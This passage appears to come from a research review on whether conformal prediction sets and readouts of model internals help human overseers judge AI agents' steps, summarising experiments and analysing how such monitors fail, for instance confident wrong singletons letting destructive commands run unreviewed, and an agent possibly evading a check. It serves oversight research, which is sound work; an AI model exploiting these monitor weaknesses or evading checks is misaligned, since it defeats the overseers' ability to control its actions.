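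On two of the three tasks, people would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer. On the emotions task, the model alone scored eight points higher than the people who saw its prediction sets, and it also scored higher on the names task. On the objects task, even people without help scored higher than the model, and the sets tended to lower people's scores on objects the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

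No group saw just one suggested answer, so the trial can't show whether sets work better than a single suggestion. The trial also used equally common labels and treated all errors as equally bad, whereas an overseer watches for rare steps that may do great harm.

### A thousand labels and distorted photographs

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include a single-answer display. Its 600 participants each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of them had no help, and the others saw either the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set with 95% target coverage. The top-one and top-ten displays gave a percentage score for each label, while the sets listed labels in order of the model's confidence without showing scores. Participants could ignore any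 advice and search a tree of categories for a label.

Twelve of each person's 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the calibration data. Half of the 16 were easy for the model and half were hard. Overall, people were right 41% of the time with no help, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with prediction sets. All three kinds of advice helped a lot, and by similar amounts on average, but their results differed widely on particular kinds of photograph.

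| Photographs | Average set length | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy | 5.0 and 28.1 | — | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |
| Undistorted, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | — | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |

The first row combines two groups of photographs, with average set lengths of 5.0 and 28.1. On a further group, undistorted hard photographs with sets averaging 51.5 labels, people with sets scored 52.8%. (The paper's running text gives average lengths of 2.6 and 19.5 for the undistorted hard photographs, but its table of stimuli assigns those figures to the easy ones.)

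On the easy distorted photographs, all three displays always contained the right label, but people scored ten points lower with sets than with the top answer alone. With sets, people had more labels to reject and couldn't see how far ahead the first one was.

On the hard distorted photographs, the sets contained the right label 90% of the time, both in the group where they averaged 30 labels and in the group where they averaged 91. The other displays were less reliable. In the first group, the top answer was never right and the top ten contained the right label for 60% of photographs. In the second, the top answer was right for 10% of photographs and the top ten contained the right label for 20%. Bad advice lowered accuracy in the second group, where people who saw the top ten scored 22 points lower than people with no help. People who saw the sets scored the same as people with no help,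 so the advantage of sets over the other displays in this group was that they didn't lower accuracy.

The sets gave that protection because they grew from a handful of labels to dozens as the photographs got worse. Sets are not guaranteed to grow this way when the data changes. Zhang and colleagues report that coverage on distorted photographs was typically about 80%, and it could be much lower with other kinds of change. In Tatsat and Shater's share-trading episode, the probe gave high confidence to wrong answers at most steps, so its sets would have been short and misleading, much like the top answers in this experiment.

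The study provides limited evidence about the effect of set length, because each group contained only ten photographs and the photographs with longer sets were easier for people. Without help, people were right 52.2% of the time on those photographs and 23.6% of the time on the ones with shorter sets. With the sets, they scored 51.1% and 45.1%. These scores don't show that long sets work as well as short ones, because compared with no help, the 30-label sets raised accuracy by 21.5 points and the 91-label sets did not raise it.

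Whether people do better overall with prediction sets or with the top answer alone depends on how many cases are hard. On distorted photographs, people did 10.1 points worse with sets than with the top answer when the photograph was easy, and 19.2 points better when it was hard (averaged over the two hard groups). Sets are therefore better overall only if more than about a third of the photographs are hard, and in the experiment half were. Most of an agent's steps are probably routine, and if they resemble the easy photographs, a single label would usually serve the overseer better.

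Some findings also concern overreliance. For the distorted photographs, 48% of the people with sets took every answer from the sets, compared with 25% of those with the top ten and 3% of those with the top answer. Those with the top answer more often checked it by searching for a better label. People also overvalued the advice. Those with sets offered to pay $1.78 on average to have them for another 16 photographs, although the sets had raised the average bonus by only about a dollar. People overvalued the other two displays by similar amounts, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure is imprecise.

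### Shorter lists or a signal of uncertainty

The two experiments compared prediction sets with different alternatives, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether sets beat other advice. Cresswell and colleagues compared sets with a list of three labels without scores, which was longer than the average set. Zhang and colleagues compared sets with displays that had scores and were often much shorter than the sets. People in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment chose from at most 20 labels, all shown on the screen, whereas Zhang and colleagues' sets could contain dozens of labels because there were 1,000 to choose from. A long list is also easy to misread. On undistorted photographs, people with sets gave 60% of their wrong answers when the right label was in the set.

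The experiments also used different photographs. Cresswell and colleagues drew their test cases from the same source as the calibration data, so both kinds of list kept their coverage. On the other experiment's hard, distorted photographs, the top-ten lists contained the right label only 40% of the time on average, compared with 90% for the sets. The sets therefore helped on these photographs partly because they showed the right answer more often, an advantage that the matched-coverage trial deliberately ruled out.

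Even with matched coverage, a set can help because it leaves fewer labels to choose from and because its length indicates how certain the model is. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates how the first can work without the second by simulating two kinds of decision maker. An expert verifier always recognises the right label if it is in the set, so her accuracy equals the coverage. A random guesser picks any label in the set, so if the set has *k* labels and includes the right one, she is right with probability 1/*k*.

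On the names task, someone who picked a label at random from each top-three list would be right 33% of the time, since 98.3% of the lists contain the right label. With prediction sets, which average 1.82 labels and contain the right one 98.2% of the time, she would be right at least 54% of the time, assuming that coverage is the same for sets of every length. She would gain more than 20 points even without knowing what a long set means.

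Real people lie somewhere between these extremes. We can't tell from Cresswell and colleagues' design how much of the gain came from shorter lists and how much from length signalling the model's confidence, because their sets were both shorter on average and variable in length. A top-three list labelled "sure" or "unsure" would have given the signal without shortening the list. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two effects either, since their displays differed in length, scores and coverage. Cresswell and colleagues also found that sets containing a single answer helped most, which fits a third explanation, that perhaps people mainly benefit from being given one answer when the model is confident.

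The distinction between verifying and guessing matters even more for concept sets. Someone who reads "bottle opener" can check the label against the photograph, but an overseer who reads {evading a check, following instructions} can't look at the activations and can only compare the labels with what the agent has written and done. When that evidence is inconclusive, she is close to guessing at random, and each extra label makes her much less likely to pick the right one. With 95% coverage and two labels in every set, a verifier would be right 95% of the time and a guesser less than half the time.

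### Unequal benefits

A display can raise average accuracy and still fail on some kinds of case. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with another 600 people and three new tasks: recognising occupations in photographs, occupations in short biographies, and emotions in voice recordings. They grouped the cases, not the participants, and asked whether sets helped people equally with each group, such as photographs of younger and older people.

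One version of the sets used a single threshold for all cases. Another used a separate threshold for each group, so that every group got about 90% coverage. In a third, called average-*k*, the sets also varied in length, but its cutoff was set to give a certain average length, without a conformal guarantee. The table shows how much more each version improved the odds of a right answer for the most-helped group than for the least-helped group.

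| Task | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Average-*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in photographs, by age | 26% | 51% | 11% |
| Occupations in biographies, by gender | 12% | 33% | 34% |
| Emotions in voices, by gender | 1% | 28% | 2% |

Equalizing coverage between groups made the benefits less equal on every task. In the photograph task, the model was less accurate on photographs of older people, so with one threshold the sets for those photographs contained the right label less often. Raising coverage for the harder group means adding labels to its sets, while the easier group's sets can lose some. Separate thresholds reduced the coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 points to 2.6, but increased the gap in average set length from 0.75 labels to 3.16. People do better with shorter sets, so the group that was already easier gained more. For photographs of older people, the estimated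 odds of a right answer fell below those with no help, although this drop was not statistically significant.

The researchers recommend equalizing set length instead, but this would not always be enough. In the biographies task, the average-*k* sets had almost identical lengths for men and women, yet produced the largest gap for that task. The gaps are also noisy. Each gap is the difference between the most-helped and least-helped groups, so chance alone will produce some gap, especially with four age groups and 50 people per version. The increase under separate thresholds is more convincing because it occurred in all three tasks.

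The average-*k* results also bear on the first premise, because these sets have no guarantee but improved accuracy about as much as the conformal ones. In the voices task, they raised the odds of a right answer by 30% to 32%, compared with 34% to 36% for the conformal sets with one threshold. People seem to benefit from a good short list whether or not it has a guarantee, which is an example of the "murky relationship" that Hullman and colleagues see between coverage and what decision makers need.

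*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with language models in place of people. Separate thresholds again produced larger gaps than a single one on all three tasks, but the sizes of the gaps differed from those found with people. The gap for voices was 79%, compared with 28% for people, and the gap for biographies was 8%, compared with 33%. This supports the general direction of the effect but does not replicate it in people. The paper presents the method as a cheap way to decide which studies to run with people.

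An overseer could meet the same problem if a team calibrated separately for familiar and unfamiliar tools. Both groups would have the promised coverage, but the sets for unfamiliar tools would be longer and would help her least where she probably needs the most help. Class-conditional coverage for "high risk" also lengthens sets. That coverage may still be useful, because these trials counted every error equally, whereas an overseer may accept a few longer sets to avoid missing one destructive command.

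### Doctors and several options

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Experts might use a list better because they know more about the task. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians descriptions of difficult sepsis cases and asked how they would treat each patient with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The physicians saw one recommended treatment, a list of two or three options to consider, or a list of one to three options to avoid. Each physician also had one case without advice. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance.

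Unlike conformal sets, these lists had no coverage guarantee, and a physician could not tell from a list's length how certain the system was. The advice was also often bad. The system's recommendations had looked better than the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but not in complex cases, which were the only cases used in the experiment.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
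|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | — |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, though only its advantage over the options to avoid was statistically significant. None of the three kinds of advice was reliably better or worse than no advice. Sivaraman and colleagues expected the lists to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving more of the decision to them, but found signs of the opposite. Physicians given a poor single recommendation often chose a neighbouring treatment, with a little more fluid or a little less of a drug, and these plans were much better than those further from the recommendation. Physicians given options to consider picked a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without advice, and did so about as often when the list was bad.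 One physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

A list of options to avoid is perhaps the advice closest to a safety warning, and it also misled people. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. An overseer who trusts a "high risk" label in the same way will stop some of an agent's steps that she should have allowed.

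In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing suggestions from an AI agent built on a language model. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the agent disagreed, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, so making their own diagnosis first did not fully protect them from the agent's errors.

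Several answers from a language model to the same question can work like an informal prediction set. In interviews for *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some people who saw ten such answers took agreement between them as a sign that the answer was right, and said that disagreement would lower their trust. This is sensible, and it suggests that people can learn from how much the answers vary without being trained to do so. The approach fails when the model repeats the same mistake in all ten answers, because samples from one model are not independent evidence.

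### People with AI against the better of the two

On two of Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, the sets helped people, but the model alone would have done better still. This pattern is common. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments of many kinds. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on a scale much like Cohen's *d*, but they did worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone by 0.23. In tasks with a fixed list of options, this shortfall was 0.27.

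When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In their example, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

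The trial with top-three lists fits this pattern on all three tasks, but the experiment with 1,000 labels seems not to. On the mix of photographs each person saw, the model's top answer was right about 57% of the time and people alone were right 41% of the time, but people with sets were right 66% of the time. The choice of photographs probably explains the exception, because half were hard for the model and so left people many errors to correct. On ordinary photographs from the same collection, the model's top answer was right 82.5% of the time, so people would have had far fewer errors to correct.

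Better AI has not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have missed or misread some studies, but the estimates are close to those from 2024 and come from almost entirely different experiments. Crowdworkers also tended to gain less from AI than other participants. Both 2024 experiments on prediction sets recruited crowdworkers, so professional overseers might gain more, although the sepsis physicians showed no clear benefit.

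Advice can change people's confidence as well as their accuracy. People in the two experiments on sets weren't asked how confident they were in each answer, so those experiments can't show whether sets make people wrongly confident. Other kinds of advice can do this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people scored 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing the answer of an AI that was right about 76% of the time. Seeing an explanation of the answer then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. A readout of an agent's internal state could easily have the same effect, since it looks like an explanation.

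People may need feedback to benefit from such information. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI achieved alone when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with worse results when they didn't. This is a correlation across very different studies, but it suggests caution about Cresswell and colleagues' positive results, because their participants saw the right answer after every trial. Someone overseeing an agent may never find out whether the user wanted a command she approved, and she rarely learns what would have happened after a step she stopped.

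In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI advised on the whole decision and a person then made it, as in the experiments with sets. In the 2026 data, combinations that divided the work performed better relative to both people alone and the better partner, though this too is only a correlation. For the command to delete old branches, a classifier could estimate how destructive it is, and the overseer could focus on whether the user had asked for it.

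## Restricting the choice and handing cases to a person

In the experiments on photographs, comments and names, people could ignore the prediction set and give any answer. A designer can instead make people choose from the set, or use its size to decide whether a person handles the case. The same set can lead to different decisions depending on which of these three ways it is used.

Suppose an agent is about to delete the old branches, and its probe produces the set {low risk, medium risk}. Company policy is to run low-risk commands, back up the files before running medium-risk ones, and stop high-risk ones. The overseer has read the command and thinks it is high-risk because colleagues use the shared copies.

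| Use of the set | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | She can choose any label and chooses "high" | The command does not run |
| Menu | She can't choose "high", so she chooses "medium" | The command runs after a backup |
| Trigger | Two labels mean the agent must ask the user, who meant her own copies | The agent deletes only the local copies |

### Choosing only from the set

Advice helps only people who can tell when to follow it. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed removing that requirement by making experts choose from the prediction set. A person's accuracy is then the coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) multiplied by how often she picks the true label when the set contains it. Someone who is right 76% of the time alone and gets sets with 95% coverage improves only if she picks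 correctly from more than 80% of the sets that contain the true label (0.76 / 0.95). Smaller sets make the choice easier but omit the true label more often, so the method searches for the coverage that gives the highest accuracy.

Straitouri and colleagues predicted people's choices with a standard model, the multinomial logit, in which removing an option doesn't change a person's relative preferences among the rest. If someone shown a cat answers "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 20% and "boat" 1%, she picks correctly from {cat, dog} with probability 0.70/0.90, or 78%, and from {cat, boat} with probability 0.70/0.71, or 99%. A menu therefore helps most when it removes the labels that people confuse with the truth. A concept menu such as {evading a check, following instructions} might keep the labels an overseer finds hardest to tell apart.

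On photographs with ten possible labels, the model predicted that simulated experts would reach 99.0% accuracy when choosing from menus built on the best classifier. That classifier scored 96.4% alone, and people alone scored 94.7%.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested menus on 2,751 people recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs with added visual noise. Each photograph had 16 possible labels, such as "chair", "bear" and "truck". People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. The researchers used 120 photographs for calibration and generated every set that conformal prediction could produce from them, so they could compare all coverage levels afterwards. In the strict version, people saw only the labels in the set. In the lenient version, they could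 also choose "Other" and then pick any label.

The strict version gave higher accuracy at every coverage level under serious consideration. At very low coverage, the accuracy of the two versions converged because many sets were empty, and both versions let people choose from all 16 labels when a set was empty.

To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted two kinds of case in the lenient version. People gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one more often than they found the right answer outside a set that lacked it. This comparison probably overstates the harm of letting people answer outside the set, because some of the wrong answers were other labels in the set, which people could also have chosen in the strict version. Directly comparing accuracy in the two versions avoids this problem, so the evidence for the strict version's advantage is more convincing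 than the explanation for it.

The classifier in this study was also nine points more accurate than people alone. Restricting people's choices gives the classifier more influence over the answer, so it should help less when the person knows more than the classifier, as an overseer might if she knows what the user wanted.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search for the best coverage level by assuming that someone who picks the right label from a menu would also have picked it from any shorter menu that contained it. A correct choice among five labels then also counts as evidence about those shorter menus. The search still requires the true label after each answer, which a team overseeing agents often won't have.

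A menu can also list actions, and choosing among actions is closer to an overseer's job. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). At each turn, the player extinguished one burning square on a ten-by-ten map. An AI agent scored every burning square, and the player could choose only among those whose scores were close to the best. One parameter set how close the scores had to be, so the menu could range from the top square alone to every burning square.

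At the best setting, players did about 30% better than players with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI agent alone, on a score that counts the squares that caught fire. This is an exception to the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, where people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. But the AI agent was far better than unaided players, so it could have achieved most of the 30% gain by itself. The researchers also seem to have picked the best setting by its results in the same games they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage such as 2.3%. The menus had no coverage guarantee.

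### When the menu leaves out the truth

A menu can raise average accuracy and still make people wrong on cases they would have got right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. The harm rate is the share of all cases in which it happens. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because one person can't meet the same case for the first time both with and without a menu.

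The paper gives two ways to handle this problem. The simpler one assumes that anyone who is right alone will also be right with any menu that contains the true label. Under that assumption, the harm rate is the share of cases in which the person is right alone but the menu omits the true label. A team can estimate this rate from people working without menus, before it restricts anyone's choices.

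No experiment can verify that assumption for individuals, so Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker one, which experiments can check. It says only that people are at least as accurate on average with a shorter menu, as long as the menu contains the truth. Some people may then lose a right answer even with a good menu, but at least as many must gain one, and only people who would have been wrong alone can gain. The harm rate therefore lies between two limits:

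- **Lower limit:** the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the menu omits the truth.
- **Upper limit:** that share plus the share in which the person is wrong alone and the menu contains the truth.

Suppose someone working alone gets 76 of 100 cases right. The menus omit the correct answer on five cases, three of which she would have got right alone, so the lower limit is 3%. The menus include the correct answer on 22 of the 24 cases she gets wrong alone, and adding these 22 to the three gives an upper limit of 25%. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the limits is often large.

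Under the simpler assumption, a team can also cap the harm. It counts the harmful omissions among *n* calibration cases and uses the shortest menus for which (omissions + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the cap. A 1% cap allows nine omissions among 999 cases and none among 99. On the noisy photographs, every rule that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and a 1% cap excluded the menus that gave the highest accuracy.

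An overseer who must choose from a menu that omits the true concept cannot give the right verdict. In Tatsat and Shater's share-trading episode, three of the five sets would have lacked the benchmark's label, so a strict menu would have guaranteed three wrong verdicts whatever the overseer noticed. A cap on average harm gives little protection when dangerous steps are rare. If ten steps in 1,000 are high-risk and the overseer would recognise eight of them alone, menus that never offer "high" harm eight of her decisions, or 0.8%, which is within a 1% cap. A safer design would restrict the labels but always leave "stop" and "investigate" available, although this gives up some of the benefit of restriction.

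The person can also propose a set first and let the system revise it. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes two requirements for the final set. It should rarely drop the true label if the person included it, and should often add the true label if she left it out. The smallest sets that meet both requirements use one threshold for the labels she named and another for the rest.

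Their own method extends this to a conversation in which both sides revise their sets several times. Like the search for the best menu, it requires the true answer after every case, which the system uses to adjust its thresholds. With a 5% limit on lost answers, an error loosens the threshold 19 times as much as a success tightens it, so the long-run error rate can't stay above 5%. This works even if the cases change or people change how they respond, so it doesn't require exchangeable data.

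Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 people, who counted shapes in pictures they saw for one second. Each person guessed a range of three consecutive numbers, saw the AI's set, looked at the picture again for half a second and revised the guess. In the version with a 5% harm limit and a loose requirement to add missing answers, people whose first range contained the correct count dropped that count 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% of the time when the set omitted it. Participants were free to keep their answers, so an omission can do harm even when the set is only advice.

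Part of that difference may come from the pictures, since the AI probably left out the correct answer more often on confusing ones. Comparing versions of the system is fairer because the researchers assigned them at random. People abandoned correct answers more often with a 30% harm limit than with a 5% one, though each version had only about 17 participants.

### Deferring some cases and showing sets for the rest

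In selective prediction, a model answers the cases it is confident about and abstains on the others. Deferral sends cases to a person, ideally taking into account how well that person would do. If a model is right on 60% of blurred photographs and the available person on 50%, a rule based only on the model's confidence might send the photographs to the person, but a good deferral rule would leave them with the model.

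Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, used a model that learns which cases to defer to a person and gives a prediction set for each of the rest. Before calibration, they remove the cases that the model would defer. The coverage guarantee still holds for the cases the model keeps, because the filter depends only on the input and is applied to new cases in the same way.

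In a simulation with 100 possible labels and an artificial expert that was right 70% of the time, deferring 20% of the cases to the expert shortened the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. Accuracy rose from 65% for the model alone to 72% for the model and expert together. The researchers then asked 60 people to label 15 photographs. Half saw an ordinary prediction set for every photograph. The rest saw shorter sets for 12 photographs and had to label the other three without a set.

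| Measure | Sets for all | Sets with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 15 photographs | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy on the 12 with sets in both groups | 81% | 88% |
| Accuracy on the 3 deferred (implied by the rows above) | about 11% | about 28% |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.31 |

The implied figures are rough because the published averages are rounded, but they suggest that people still did badly on the deferred photographs and that more than half of the overall gain came from shorter sets on the other 12. The two groups were almost equally confident, although their accuracy differed.

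On the three deferred photographs, the ordinary sets contained only wrong labels, and people who saw those sets chose a label from them in 93% of their answers. People who saw no set did better. Babbar and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of two-way choices by Bondi and colleagues, in which showing people a wrong prediction could cause more errors than deferral alone. Both results suggest hiding the model's guess when it hands a case to a person.

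Cresswell and colleagues object that the researchers hand-selected the photographs, so the test cases no longer resembled the calibration data and the coverage guarantee didn't apply. The selection also favoured deferral, because the researchers chose the three deferred photographs for having ordinary sets that lacked the true label, and chose the other 12 from those for which the new method gave shorter sets that still contained the true label. A deployed system would also defer some cases where the ordinary set contained the true label, and hiding those sets could make people less accurate. The experiment therefore shows that withholding a misleading set helps, but not that deferral helps on a typical mix of cases.

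An earlier experiment in the same paper measured confidence, which the two large trials of prediction sets did not. Thirty people labelled 18 photographs; 15 people were shown the model's top answer for each photograph and 15 were shown a prediction set. Accuracy was 76% in both groups, but people shown sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, against 5.9 in the other group. On the easiest photographs, they were also more confident (8.8 against 7.9), although they were no more accurate (87% against 90%). The evidence is weak because the groups were small and the photographs were hand-picked, but it suggests that sets can raise confidence without improving answers.

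### Acting on a singleton and asking otherwise

The simplest rule for handing a case to a person uses the length of the prediction set. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) accept the model's answer when the set has one label and send cases with longer sets to an expert. They choose the expert who has been most accurate at telling the labels in that set apart. If the set for a skin image contains two conditions, the case goes to whoever distinguishes those two best, even if another expert is better overall. Their method needed up to 91.3% fewer expert-labelled examples than methods that train a model to defer, with comparable accuracy. The tests used recorded and synthetic answers, so they can't show how people respond to a stream of difficult cases.

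An empty set needs its own rule, because its meaning depends on how the system scores labels. With the score used in the worked example of conformal prediction, an empty set usually means that no label is likely enough, so Bary and colleagues send the case to the expert who is best overall. With two other common scores, it usually means that the model is extremely confident, so they accept the model's answer. An overseer who saw only a blank display couldn't tell which of the two it meant.

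*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies the singleton rule to robots that plan with a language model. The instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there is more than one bowl. The method turns the possible next steps into a multiple-choice question and uses the model's probabilities to build a conformal set. If the set contains only one step, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person. The method is designed to reach a success rate the user chooses while asking for as little help as possible.

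Coverage can give such a guarantee because the robot succeeds whenever the set contains the right step. If that set has only one step, the robot takes it, and if it has several, a person picks the right one. This assumes that the person always picks correctly. If 90% of sets contain the right step, the robot asks a person about 40% of sets, and people pick correctly from 90% of those that contain the right step, the success rate falls from 90% to about 86%. This calculation assumes equal coverage for short and long sets. The guarantee also requires the right step to be among the options that the model generated.

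Later work addresses other weaknesses. *LBAP* (2024) also checks whether each step is feasible, to bring the planner's confidence closer to its chance of success. For long tasks, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* calibrates on whole sequences. Ashok and May's probes apply a similar rule to a language model's activations.

None of these changes removes the main danger of the rule, which is a confident but wrong singleton. Suppose the branch deletion is high-risk but the probe gives it the set {low risk}. If the set is advice, the overseer may still notice the mistake. A strict menu and a trigger both automate the decision, because the menu lets her choose only "low risk" and the trigger runs the command without showing it to her.

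In Tatsat and Shater's share-trading episode, the rule would have sent a person only the step whose set had two labels, one of them correct. The three steps with a single, wrong label needed review more, but they would have been decided automatically. The probe overstated the risk in those steps, so automatic decisions would have blocked them even though they were harmless. If a probe understates the risk, automatic decisions let harmful steps run.

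Even when coverage holds, the errors can fall mostly among singletons. If 80% of sets are singletons, coverage is 90%, and every miss is a singleton, then one in eight automatic decisions uses a wrong label. The problem can be worse when high-risk steps are rare, because sets can miss every one of them and still have high average coverage, and if those steps all get {low}, none reaches the overseer.

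A better rule for oversight would send a step to the overseer whenever its set includes "high", even if "high" is the only label. With 95% class-conditional coverage for high-risk steps, at most about 5% of them would then run without a question, as long as later steps resembled the calibration data. Reviewing a random sample of the steps that run automatically would help a team notice when later steps stop resembling that data. The overseer would get more questions, because every harmless step whose set includes "high" would also be sent.

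## Experiments that showed people a model's internal states

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given overseers prediction sets over a model's internal concepts. Some researchers have built such sets without testing them on people. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses conformal prediction to turn the output of a truth probe into a set of labels, with an empty set for statements too unusual to classify. Ashok and May calibrated probes that forecast a model's behaviour, and they too tested them on datasets, not people. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, mapped the existing interfaces to model internals and found that most serve expert auditors and few lay users. They left open whether showing a model's confidence in such an interface would help people make decisions.

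The most closely related experiments gave people either one value per concept (a score, a percentage, or a yes or no) or a description in words. They can't show how prediction sets would affect people's judgement, but they give some idea of whether people believe a readout of a model's internal states and whether it helps them judge better.

### A personality chart for chatbots

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Participants wrote its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and then chatted with it for ten minutes. Before chatting, 42 participants saw a chart of the personality their prompt was likely to produce, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the personality traits.

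The researchers computed the chart's scores in four steps.

1. For a trait such as empathy, a language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions (one asking for compassion, the other for detachment) and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
2. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, responded to every situation under every instruction, which gave 400 answers. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers dropped those that did not show the intended trait.
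3. They averaged the activations over the empathetic answers and over the unempathetic ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a trait vector **b**, a direction in the space of activations.
4. To score a participant's prompt, they took the activations **a** at its last token and computed *s* = **a**·**b** / ‖**b**‖, which measures how far the activations lie in that direction. They then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using the most extreme values from prompts written to maximise or minimise the trait.

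Participants saw the scores as a sunburst, a ring of wedges that extend further outwards for higher scores. Green marked desirable traits, red harmful ones and grey neutral ones.

Before seeing a chart, participants guessed how strongly their prompt would produce each trait. Their guesses differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They were higher than the scores for empathy, encouragement and honesty, and lower for sycophancy. But the guesses correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, so people had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. There is little reason to expect the guesses to match the scores exactly, because someone who rates a prompt 8 out of 10 for empathy isn't comparing it with the most extreme prompt a language model could write.

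The scores also varied in quality. When the researchers generated prompts that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, the requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in five of the scores. It explained only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

The chart had no measurable effect on how people designed their chatbots. Those who saw it wrote about as many versions of their prompt as those who didn't (1.64 against 1.58), and their chatbots had similar scores. Those who saw the chart were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Participants did not guess traits again at the end, so the study can't show whether the chart made anyone's predictions more accurate.

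People who saw the chart did report higher trust in their chatbot afterwards than people who did not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, *d* = 0.46, *p* = .042). But the group with the chart had started slightly higher, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .44). The trust result was also the only significant one among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, so it may be due to chance. It is clearer that people liked the chart. They rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. Yet the chart had changed nothing else that the researchers measured, so an overseer's enthusiasm for a readout is poor evidence that it helps her.

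A set-valued chart would show a range of levels for each trait, such as {2, 3, 4}, with the sets calibrated on fresh prompts whose requested levels are known. For hallucination, the sets would probably include most of the five levels, so users would see that this readout gave them little information, which the single wedge hid. But the sets would cover the level requested in the prompt, which may differ from how the chatbot behaves.

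### A chart that updates during the conversation

The same researchers then ran a larger study with 246 people, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). They used a bigger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness. They read the activations at the end of each user message, just before the model replied.

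Everyone first chatted for ten minutes without a chart. In a second session, 81 people again had only trait definitions, 85 had a static chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 had a chart that updated after every message. The updating version also had a panel that traced one trait over the conversation and alerts that marked the largest change. Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat, on scales that the researchers converted to run from −1 to 1. The error for each person was the root mean squared difference from the model's scores:

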